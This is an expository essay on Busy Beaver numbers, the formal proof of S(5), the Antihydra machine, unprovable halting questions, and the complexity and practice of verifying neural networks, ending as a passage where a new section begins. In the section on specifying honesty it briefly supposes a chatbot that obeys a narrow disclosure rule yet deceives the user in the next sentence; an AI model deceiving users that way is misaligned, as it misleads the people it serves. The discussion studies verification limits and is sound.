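Each value S(n) is a definite number because it is the largest in a finite list of running times. The table of a machine with n states has 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry is either empty or holds one of 4n instructions, because there are two symbols to write, two directions to move and n states to enter next. That makes (4n + 1)^(2n) machines, or about 16.7 trillion for n = 5.

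Yet no algorithm computes S(n) for every n. Suppose one did. To find out whether a machine with n states halts on the blank tape, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. This would solve the halting problem for every input, because extra states can write any input on the tape before the main program begins. The same argument rules out an algorithm that computes only an upper bound for S(n). S therefore eventually outgrows every computable function, including the Ackermann function.

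The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Until 2024, nobody could show that this was the maximum.

### The proof that S(5) = 47,176,870

The proof comes from bbchallenge, an online collaboration that the computer scientist Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic post, and some are anonymous. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof for human readers.

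The first task was to reduce the number of machines. The enumeration starts by running a machine with an empty table. Whenever a run reaches an empty entry, the enumeration makes one copy of the machine for each way of filling that entry and continues running every copy. Entries that a run never reaches stay empty, so a single copy stands for all the machines that differ only in those entries. This reduces 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789.

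The machines that halt are easy to classify, because an ordinary computer can run 47 million steps. For the others, the group wrote a series of deciders, which are algorithms that recognise some kinds of behaviour and otherwise give no answer, so they are sound but not complete. The simplest ones detect loops. Almost all the rest look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting configuration, and in which every step from a member leads to another member. A machine with such a set can never halt.

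A simple example is a machine that writes a 1 whenever it reads a 0, moves right, stays in the same state, and has no instruction for reading a 1. The set consists of all tapes with a block of ones, zeros everywhere else, and the machine on the first zero to the right of the block. The blank tape belongs to the set, as a block of length zero. Each step makes the block one longer, and the machine never reads a 1. For more complicated machines, the decider has to find the set itself. One technique, which tracks only the short strings of symbols that can occur on the tape, settled more than 99.87 per cent of the machines that the loop detectors had left over.

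The deciders failed on 13 machines, and members of the group wrote a separate proof for each. One of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

Coq (since renamed Rocq) is a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. Here it checks that the enumeration misses no machine, that each decider is right whenever it gives an answer, and that the 13 individual proofs are valid. It also runs the deciders on all the machines. Readers therefore have to trust only Coq. The proof of S(4) = 107 that Allen Brady published in 1983 required more trust, because he had examined the last machines in long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, Marcelo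 Fornet and others finished translating the proof of S(5) into Lean, a second, independently written proof assistant, on 25 July, so both programs have now checked the result. Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude for all but two of the machines.

### Antihydra

The six-state game includes a machine that nobody has been able to classify. Contributors to bbchallenge isolated it in June 2024 and called it Antihydra. Its table has twelve entries, one of them empty, and its behaviour reduces to a few lines of arithmetic on two numbers, h and c.

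1. Start with h = 8 and c = 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
3. If c is now −1, halt.
4. Otherwise add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and go back to step 2.

The first seven rounds go as follows.

| Round | h | Even or odd | c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
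| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 |

The Turing machine stores these numbers as two blocks of ones with a zero between them, the first of length c and the second of length h − 4. It carries out each round by moving back and forth over the blocks, which takes 47 steps for the first round and 2,713 for the sixth. Since each even value of h adds 2 to c and each odd value subtracts 1, the machine halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

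To estimate how likely that is, suppose that each value of h is even or odd with equal probability, like the toss of a fair coin. Let P(n) be the probability that c ever reaches −1 when it now stands at n. After one more toss, c stands at n − 1 or at n + 2, so

P(n) = ½·P(n − 1) + ½·P(n + 2).

Substituting P(n) = x^n gives x^3 − 2x + 1 = 0, which factors as (x − 1)(x^2 + x − 1) = 0. The solutions are 1, about 0.618 and about −1.618. On average c rises by half a unit per toss, so P(n) must shrink towards zero as n grows, which happens only for x ≈ 0.618. Because P(−1) = 1, P(n) = 0.618^(n+1).

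At the start, with c = 0, the estimate gives a 62 per cent chance of halting. The first three numbers are even, which moves c away from the halting condition, and it has kept climbing. Contributors have followed Antihydra for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, using a shortcut that skips many rounds at once. After those rounds, c is above 2^37. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* puts the remaining probability of halting below 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565. Busy Beaver researchers call such a machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

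### Why the estimate is not a proof

The coin model has a partial mathematical justification. Whether each of the first n values of h is even or odd depends only on the last n binary digits of the starting value, and each of the 2^n possible patterns comes from exactly one choice of those digits. If someone draws the starting value at random from the numbers below 2^n, the first n rounds therefore behave exactly like n fair coin tosses. This result describes typical starting values, and it covers only as many rounds as the starting value has digits. Antihydra always starts at 8, which has four binary digits. Its run is a fixed calculation, so its probability of halting is either 0 or 1.

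A proof would only need to show that odd numbers never make up more than two thirds of the values so far, not that the sequence looks random. But mathematicians know very little about the order in which even and odd values appear. BusyBeaverWiki records one theorem, that the order is not a Sturmian word, the least complicated kind of sequence that never settles into repetition. On 29 October 2026, the wiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved.

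The values of h − 1 begin 7, 11, 17, 26, 39. By a method of Andrew Odlyzko and Herbert Wilf, each equals K·(3/2)^n rounded down, for a constant K of about 7.86, so h is odd exactly when the fractional part of (K/2)·(3/2)^n is below one half. Kurt Mahler asked a similar question in 1968: is there any positive number ξ, which he called a Z-number, for which the fractional part of ξ·(3/2)^n is below one half for every n? Antihydra's question concerns only one such sequence, whose fractional parts would have to be below one half more than two thirds of the time, rather than always, for the program to halt.

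Mathematicians have proved that for almost every ξ, the fractional parts spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. That theorem does not establish this for any particular number, such as K/2. Even a proof for K/2 would not be enough to rule out halting, because a sequence that spreads evenly in the long run can still have long uneven stretches. The proof would also have to limit how uneven the sequence can be after round 2^38.

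Antihydra also resembles the Collatz problem, in which one repeatedly halves a number if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is an odd number n. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, October 2026) still described it as a notoriously difficult open problem. John Conway proved in 1972 that a general version, in which the remainder on division by some fixed number determines which multiplication to apply, is undecidable. No algorithm can take every such rule and starting number and determine whether the sequence reaches 1. The theorem does not apply to any single rule and starting number, so it leaves both the Collatz conjecture and Antihydra open. It does mean nobody should hope for a general method that settles Antihydra along with all its relatives.

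### Cryptids

Antihydra is a cryptid, a small program that follows a simple known rule but whose halting depends on a hard unsolved problem. Shawn Ligocki proposed the term "cryptid" in October 2023 when he announced Bigfoot, a machine with three states and three symbols. The definition is partly subjective, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* notes, because people have to judge which rules are simple and which problems are hard.

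Antihydra and Bigfoot turned up in searches through all machines of a given size. People built other cryptids deliberately by translating a famous problem into a program. One machine with 25 states halts if and only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore require settling that conjecture. Another machine, with 14 states, halts if and only if the Collatz rule has a cycle other than 4, 2, 1.

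A machine can also leave the list of cryptids. In 1965, James Randels described a machine with fewer than 400 states that halts if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. It was a cryptid until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994. A 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false has existed since 2016, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reduced the number of states to 95. Alpöge's proof in November showed that both the 744-state and 95-state machines run forever.

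Not every cryptid is probviously non-halting. By the same kind of estimate, several six-state machines almost certainly halt, but after too many steps to simulate. Another machine has an estimated 40 per cent chance of halting and a 60 per cent chance of eventually repeating one pattern as it moves along the tape.

### How far S(6) is from an answer

In June 2025, an anonymous contributor called mxdys, who also wrote the Coq proof for S(5), found the six-state machine that holds the current record for most steps before halting. It runs for more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, 10^(10^(10^…)). The height of this tower is itself a tower of tens, whose own height is a tower of eight tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that writing such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible.

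Nobody ran the machine that long. Even 10^120 operations, Lloyd's limit for the whole universe, would not bring a computer noticeably closer to the halt. But the machine follows exact rules like Antihydra's, each covering a huge number of steps, and these can be combined into larger rules until they reach the halt. A question about a computation too long to run can therefore still be feasible to answer, if the computation is regular enough.

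To find S(6), someone has to classify every six-state machine as halting or running forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsettled cases as of 30 October 2026, counting a group of machines as one case if a proof shows that they either all halt or all run forever. Counted separately, there were 1,303 machines. The wiki also gives an "informal" count of 998. In May 2023 the list had 1,458,704 entries.

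AI tools do a growing share of this work. The list of undecided machines shrank from 1,003 on 30 August 2026 to 608 two months later, about as large a fall as in the previous nine months. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. In the neighbouring two-state, five-symbol problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 and the theorem prover Aristotle produced 22 proofs in Lean. By 3 November mxdys had confirmed the results in Coq, which left 37 machines undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 re-proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the formal proof of S(4) with no human input beyond the prompt.

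Dos Santos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested how well a system based on the company's Gemini model could analyse the unsettled machines. The system runs a machine for a while and compresses the tape into blocks of repeated symbols. The model then proposes arithmetic rules for how the blocks change, tests them on further runs, writes an informal proof and translates it into Lean. For eleven six-state machines with no published analysis, the system found and proved exact rules similar to Antihydra's. Nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts. The team calls them cryptids only provisionally, because the bbchallenge community reserves the name for machines whose arithmetic problem it judges to be hard.

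This limits what we can infer about S(6) from the falling count of unsettled machines. Automated tools remove the machines that have a findable proof and turn some of the others into exact arithmetic questions. But S(6) remains unknown as long as even one machine is unsettled, and Antihydra still is.

### Unsolved and unprovable

For some small machines, people have proved that certain axioms cannot show that the machine runs forever, which is a stronger result than nobody having found a proof yet. The standard example is the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, which Aaronson used in his dispute with Zeilberger. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but nobody can prove that from the ZF axioms, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The ZF axioms also cannot prove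 the value of S(n) when n is the number of states in such a machine. Anyone who knew that value could in principle run the machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that ZF is consistent.

In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose halting ZF cannot settle. It had about 7,900 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces how others reduced the number to 748 in the same month and to 432 by August 2025. The number fell four more times in October 2026, reaching 215 on 21 October. Contributors found two of these four machines with ChatGPT's help, and Claude helped to write the formal proof for the 215-state machine.

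Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is much weaker than ZF. It cannot prove that ZF is consistent either, so it cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts. A smaller machine may also be beyond Peano arithmetic. A bulletin entry that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on the social network Mastodon describes a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra on 16 November, that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory from 1937, is inconsistent. New Foundations includes everything in Peano arithmetic, so if Peano arithmetic could prove New Foundations consistent, New Foundations could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that the 192-state machine never halts, but Peano arithmetic cannot settle the question.

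Mathematicians who trust ZF have no doubt that the 215-state machine runs forever. They believe this for the same reasons they believe the axioms, and lack only a proof from the axioms themselves. By contrast, nobody has proved from any accepted axioms whether Antihydra halts, or shown that such a proof is impossible.

A number can also be well defined even if its value cannot be proved. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether BB(1000) is a concrete number, given that set theory cannot determine it. Aaronson replies in *Busy Beaver Updates* that it is well defined. He adds that set theory can prove every true statement of the form "BB(1000) is at least k", because following the right machine for k steps is enough. The theory cannot prove that no other machine halts later.

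The smallest n for which ZF fails to determine S(n) is at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and at most 10 for Peano arithmetic. After the six-state record of 2025, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess. His guess is a judgement about how quickly small machines become complicated, and no theorem supports a figure near 10.

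### Conway's unsettleable problems

In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), Conway argued that unprovable truths may be as simple as the Collatz problem. His main example multiplies an even number by 3/2, and multiplies an odd number by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34. The question is whether it ever returns to 8. If even and odd numbers are about equally common, the sequence grows on average by a factor of 9/8 every two steps. The further it climbs, the less likely a return becomes, so it almost certainly never returns, but nobody could prove this when Conway wrote.

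His argument that nobody ever will has three steps, the first of which relies on his 1972 theorem. If there were a proof for every sequence that never reaches its target, an algorithm could decide any case in the family by running the sequence while searching for a proof. No such algorithm exists, so for any sound set of axioms, some of these sequences never reach their target but can't be proved from the axioms to avoid it.

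The second step is the speculative one. A proof gives a reason why something must be true, and Conway saw no sign of a reason here. As the numbers grow, a return becomes less likely, and it just happens never to occur. If nothing else rules out a return, there is nothing on which to base a proof.

The third step explains why we should not expect a proof of unprovability either. If the sequence did return to 8, the calculation would prove it. So anyone who showed that the axioms can neither prove nor refute a return would also have shown that the sequence never returns. They could not show this from the same axioms, because those axioms would then refute a return. People would keep failing to settle the question without learning why. Conway called such problems unsettleable.

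The first step is a theorem, but it does not establish how simple the unprovable problems can be. To prove undecidability, Conway encoded arbitrary programs in the rules, and rules that encode a complicated program need many cases. His 2013 example has only three. Dos Santos and colleagues raise the same possibility for the six-state cryptids but call it speculative.

The second step treats the lack of a visible reason as evidence that no reason exists, an inference that has often been wrong in this field. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of S(4) seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady settled it twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870, which has since been proved. Skelet #1 looks patternless for longer than any computer could follow it step by step, and then it loops. A proof that one of the six-state machines runs forever used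 the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a result about logarithms that has no obvious connection with Turing machines. By September 2026 contributors had found a proof that doesn't need the theorem.

AI's speed in settling famous problems in 2026 adds to this record. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took 88 hours and as many as 10,000 AI agents (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude first ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. A footnote in his announcement put a prose version at more than 250,000 pages (Geek News Central, *The Unreadable Proof #1888*, 2026). Within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines (thezvi, *AI #196*). Unaided mathematicians could not have found a proof that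 first appears at such a length. So when people fail to find a proof for a century and a half, it may be because the proof was too long for them.

A defender of Conway can reply that his argument was never about these problems. Mathematicians had a reason to expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and they had built a large theory around it before any machine worked on it. Conway's argument concerns sequences with no known structure beyond the rule that generates them. The Google DeepMind experiment is more relevant to those sequences, and it produced exact rules for eleven machines without settling any of them. The results of 2026 are a strong reason not to call a problem unprovable because it is old. We can infer much less from them about Antihydra, because an unprovable truth and one whose proof nobody has found yet would look exactly the same today.

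## Checking a neural network over all its inputs

There is a guaranteed method for determining whether a neural network can ever produce a forbidden output, but none is known for determining whether Antihydra halts. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. Checking it is difficult because it could receive so many different inputs.

### The reachability problem

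A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The final layer outputs its weighted sums without applying ReLU. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, define the reachability problem as deciding whether any input in a given region makes a network produce an output in a given set. Linear inequalities describe both the region and the set. If the set contains the outputs that a specification forbids, any such input is a counterexample showing that the network violates the specification.

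Suppose a network labels handwritten digits, and we want to know whether small changes to one image of a 7 can change the label. The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a chosen amount. The forbidden set contains the outputs in which some other digit scores at least as high as 7. We check each of the nine other digits separately.

Checking a network by trying every input is infeasible. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. Even if each pixel of a given image changes by at most one grey level, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, images to check, while Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is 10^120 operations. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the network and look at the output must try every input in the worst case, because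 the network may fail on any input it skips. Useful verifiers therefore analyse the weights.

The weights help because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which hidden units are active, meaning that their sums are positive, we know which units pass their sums on and which output zero. The question then becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k patterns of active and inactive units, so the problem is decidable by checking them all. But ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLUs per network, which allows about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

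### Turning a logic formula into a network

No known algorithm can check every neural network over all its inputs in less than exponential time. A fast algorithm would also solve SAT quickly, because we can translate any logical formula into a network with one hidden layer.

Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, where each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables) of which at least one must be true. The network has one input x for each variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each clause, let s be the sum of its literals, counting a variable as x and a negated variable as 1 − x. The network's single output is the sum of two kinds of term:

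- for each clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − s);
- for each variable, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x).

A clause term is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when s is at least 1. A variable term is the distance between x and ½, so it is at most ½ and equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach m + n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal, which means the inputs are a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives an output of m + n/2.

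For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" are both true when exactly one variable is true. With two clauses and two variables, the target is 2 + 1 = 3.

| x | y | "x or y" | "not x or not y" | Variable terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows why the variable terms are necessary. Its two half-true variables satisfy both clauses according to the sums, but they don't correspond to any assignment. The variable terms keep the output below 3.

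Clauses with three literals work the same way, so a fast algorithm for reachability would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The network needs only 2n + m ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange use this construction, with the output shifted by m, to prove that reachability is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Guy Katz and colleagues had claimed NP-completeness in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first solvers for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. In the NP-hardness half, the part meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the bad input as the certificate, without showing that such an input can always be written in polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active units, which takes one bit per ReLU and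 can be checked by solving a linear program.

Other restrictions don't make the problem easy either. It remains NP-hard if the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, it is hard to verify that the output stays below a threshold on any input region that is not flat. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the problem also stays hard after random changes to the parameters, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

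NP-completeness also affects how easily each answer can be checked. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Nobody knows a form of safety certificate that is always short, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one, so a proof that a network is safe may have to be exponentially long.

### Why faster 3-SAT algorithms do not help

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 do not make networks quick to check. The construction above turns formulas into networks, so it would let a fast network checker solve 3-SAT, but it does not let a fast 3-SAT algorithm check networks.

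Because reachability is in NP, networks can also be translated into formulas, but the formula must encode the network's arithmetic bit by bit. Multiplying one value by a 32-bit weight takes hundreds of logical variables, and even a small network has thousands of weights, so the formula has far more variables than the network has ReLUs. The new algorithms save no time on formulas of practical size, so trying all 2^k patterns of active ReLUs would be much faster than running them on the formula.

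The refutation may still affect some theorems about networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. Claims this precise usually rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they would need a new basis.

### Smooth units and an open problem about exponentials

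Many networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, e^z/(e^z + 1), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fixing which units are active no longer makes such a network linear, and it is not even clear that exact verification is decidable.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true when the statements may also use the exponential function e^x, and nobody knows the answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid, the closely related tanh and a unit based on the logarithm. It proves that the verification of such networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

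Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that the theory of the real exponential field is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, gave a new proof that also assumes the conjecture. *Verisig* (2018) proved decidability without the conjecture for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the parameters.

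Two facts make this open problem less important to engineers. If the verifier's estimate of the largest output is allowed to be off by a small fixed amount, the problem becomes decidable and, as Isac and colleagues note, NP-complete. A network on a real computer also uses numbers of limited precision, so it has finitely many inputs, and trying them all would settle the question in principle.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

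Verifiers avoid checking most of the 2^k patterns by calculating limits on what the network can output over a whole region of inputs at once. To show that an output never reaches some threshold, a typical verifier takes these steps.

1. Start with the allowed range of each input.
2. Work forward through the layers and calculate a range for each unit's weighted sum. If the sum is always positive or always negative in the region, the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly.
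3. If the sum z can have either sign, enclose ReLU(z) between two straight lines. The upper line joins the correct values at the two ends of z's range. The lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.
4. Combine these lines into one linear function of the inputs that the output can never exceed, and find its maximum over the region, which is easy for a linear function.
5. If the maximum is below the threshold, the proof is complete. If not, look for a counterexample by following the slope of the output uphill from many starting points.
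6. If the search finds none, choose an unstable unit, split the region into the part where its sum is positive and the part where it is negative, and return to step 2 for each part.

Steps 2 to 4 are called bound propagation, and the whole procedure, including the splitting, is called branch-and-bound. It is sound because the bounds can only overestimate the range of possible values. It is also complete if it finds an exact solution to the linear program for each part that has no unstable units left, but this can take up to 2^k parts. Some tools split the input ranges instead, which works well when a network has few inputs.

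The formula network shows how each step tightens the bound. If we add the clauses "x or not y" and "not x or y" to the two above, the four clauses together exclude every assignment, so the output should never reach its new target of 4 + 1 = 5.

Simple ranges give a poor bound of 6, because the clause terms add up to at most 4 and each of the four ReLUs in the variable terms is at most ½. These ranges allow ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(½ − x) to both be ½ at once, which is impossible. The upper lines for these two ReLUs, x/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to ½ for every x. The same holds for y, so using the upper lines lowers the bound to 5, which is still too high to rule out 5.

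We now split on the sign of x − ½. Where x is at least ½, its variable term is exactly x − ½. The two clauses that contain "not x" subtract ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 1) from the output. With slope α = ½, the lower lines show that the sum of these two ReLUs is at least (x − y)/2 + (x + y − 1)/2 = x − ½, which cancels the variable term. The output is therefore at most 4 plus ½ for y, or 4.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds where x is at most ½. Together, the two cases prove that no assignment or fractional input reaches 5.

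Some tools track the possible values as a geometric shape. The method in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) encloses each layer's possible values in a zonotope, a box whose sides may slant. It computes exactly how a linear layer transforms the zonotope. For any other layer, it uses a linear approximation and enlarges the zonotope enough to cover the error.

### The 2026 verification competition

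Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The tool follows the steps above, adjusts the slopes α automatically to tighten the bounds, and processes many parts of the region at once on a graphics processor.

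Each question had its own time limit and was run on a rented cloud machine with a single graphics processor. The table gives the winner's results on seven of the 24 sets of questions. Limits marked "about" are averages.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
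| Logic formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Labelling photos (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Labelling photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Labelling photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Labelling photos with small transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

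These figures are not success rates for typical images. The last set, for example, excludes images that basic bound propagation could verify easily and images for which an attack found a counterexample.

The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Four tools also settled all 100 SAT ReLU questions, which encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in networks much like the one above. Small networks of the kind used in the hardness proof can therefore be easy to check in practice.

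Branching accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, an entry that only searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds, without branching, settled 1,551 questions, fewer than half of the winner's total. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branching does not explain the whole gap. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

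The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to check. The competition's winner settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but only 62 per cent of those about transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Some of the questions about the large network allow changes to only a few pixels, which probably leaves most of its units stable. The transformers contain multiplications and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. The competition included a program that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

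Training can make networks easier to verify, but less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. The tool ran out of time on 2,994, or 5 per cent. One of the networks labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the tool could prove that 66 per cent kept their correct label under small changes. A wider version labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the tool could prove this for only 60.3 per cent, and it timed out more than twice as often, on 14.3 per cent.

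A verifier is also software and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on questions with counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network in use rounds at every step, so an output very close to the threshold may end up on the other side. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

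### Language models and the missing specification

Language models are much larger than the networks in the competition. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest competition network. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, had about a trillion. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their newest models.

Results on real language models are still partial. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. In the second layer, the method certified 47.9 per cent of one kind of query about the model's attention for perturbations of size 0.001, compared with 0.2 per cent for standard bound propagation. These figures do not cover the text the model produces.

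Text also makes the region of inputs harder to describe. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are more than 10^120 possible prompts of 26 tokens. A few inequalities can describe an enormous region of images, such as all those with every pixel within one grey level of a given image, but no such inequalities describe "every way of asking this question". *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that verification needs a set of texts with a compact formal description, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. The paper rejects limiting how fast a model's output may change as its input changes, because the limit applies to distances between vectors rather than to differences in text, and because it would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require.

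The safeNLP questions are one attempt to get around this. One of their two topics is whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The designers generated variants of each user question, including paraphrases from a language model, and a separate model converted each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box containing those points. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

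Across both topics, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence, while a paraphrase that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only the classifier with 4,000 parameters, not the model that produced the numbers or the chatbot that writes the reply. The chatbot could still give an untruthful answer even if the classifier recognises the question.

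Honesty is much harder to specify than this. A verifier needs a set of forbidden outputs, but whether a sentence is dishonest depends on more than its words, since someone can say something false by mistake or mislead by saying something true. If honesty means asserting only what one believes, the specification must define a model's beliefs in terms of its internal numbers, and there is no agreed formula for that. If it means saying only what is true, the specification must include the relevant facts about the world.

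Developers can replace honesty with an exact rule, such as that the model never begins its reply with "No" when the prompt is on a list of questions about whether it is a machine. A verifier could in principle check that rule, but a model could obey it and still deceive the user in the next sentence. To rule that out, the specification would have to cover the whole reply, which a language model produces by running its network once per token.

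## Models that can keep computing

Unlike an image classifier, a language model runs its network again for every token, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs. How long the computation lasts depends on what the model writes, so some questions about it resemble the halting problem.

Several kinds of system take their own output as input. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates each time it reads a symbol. A transformer, the design behind most language models, adds each new token to its text and reads the text again, so it can write out steps of reasoning and use them later. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and lets it save notes, call tools or execute code.

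### Where the unlimited memory comes from

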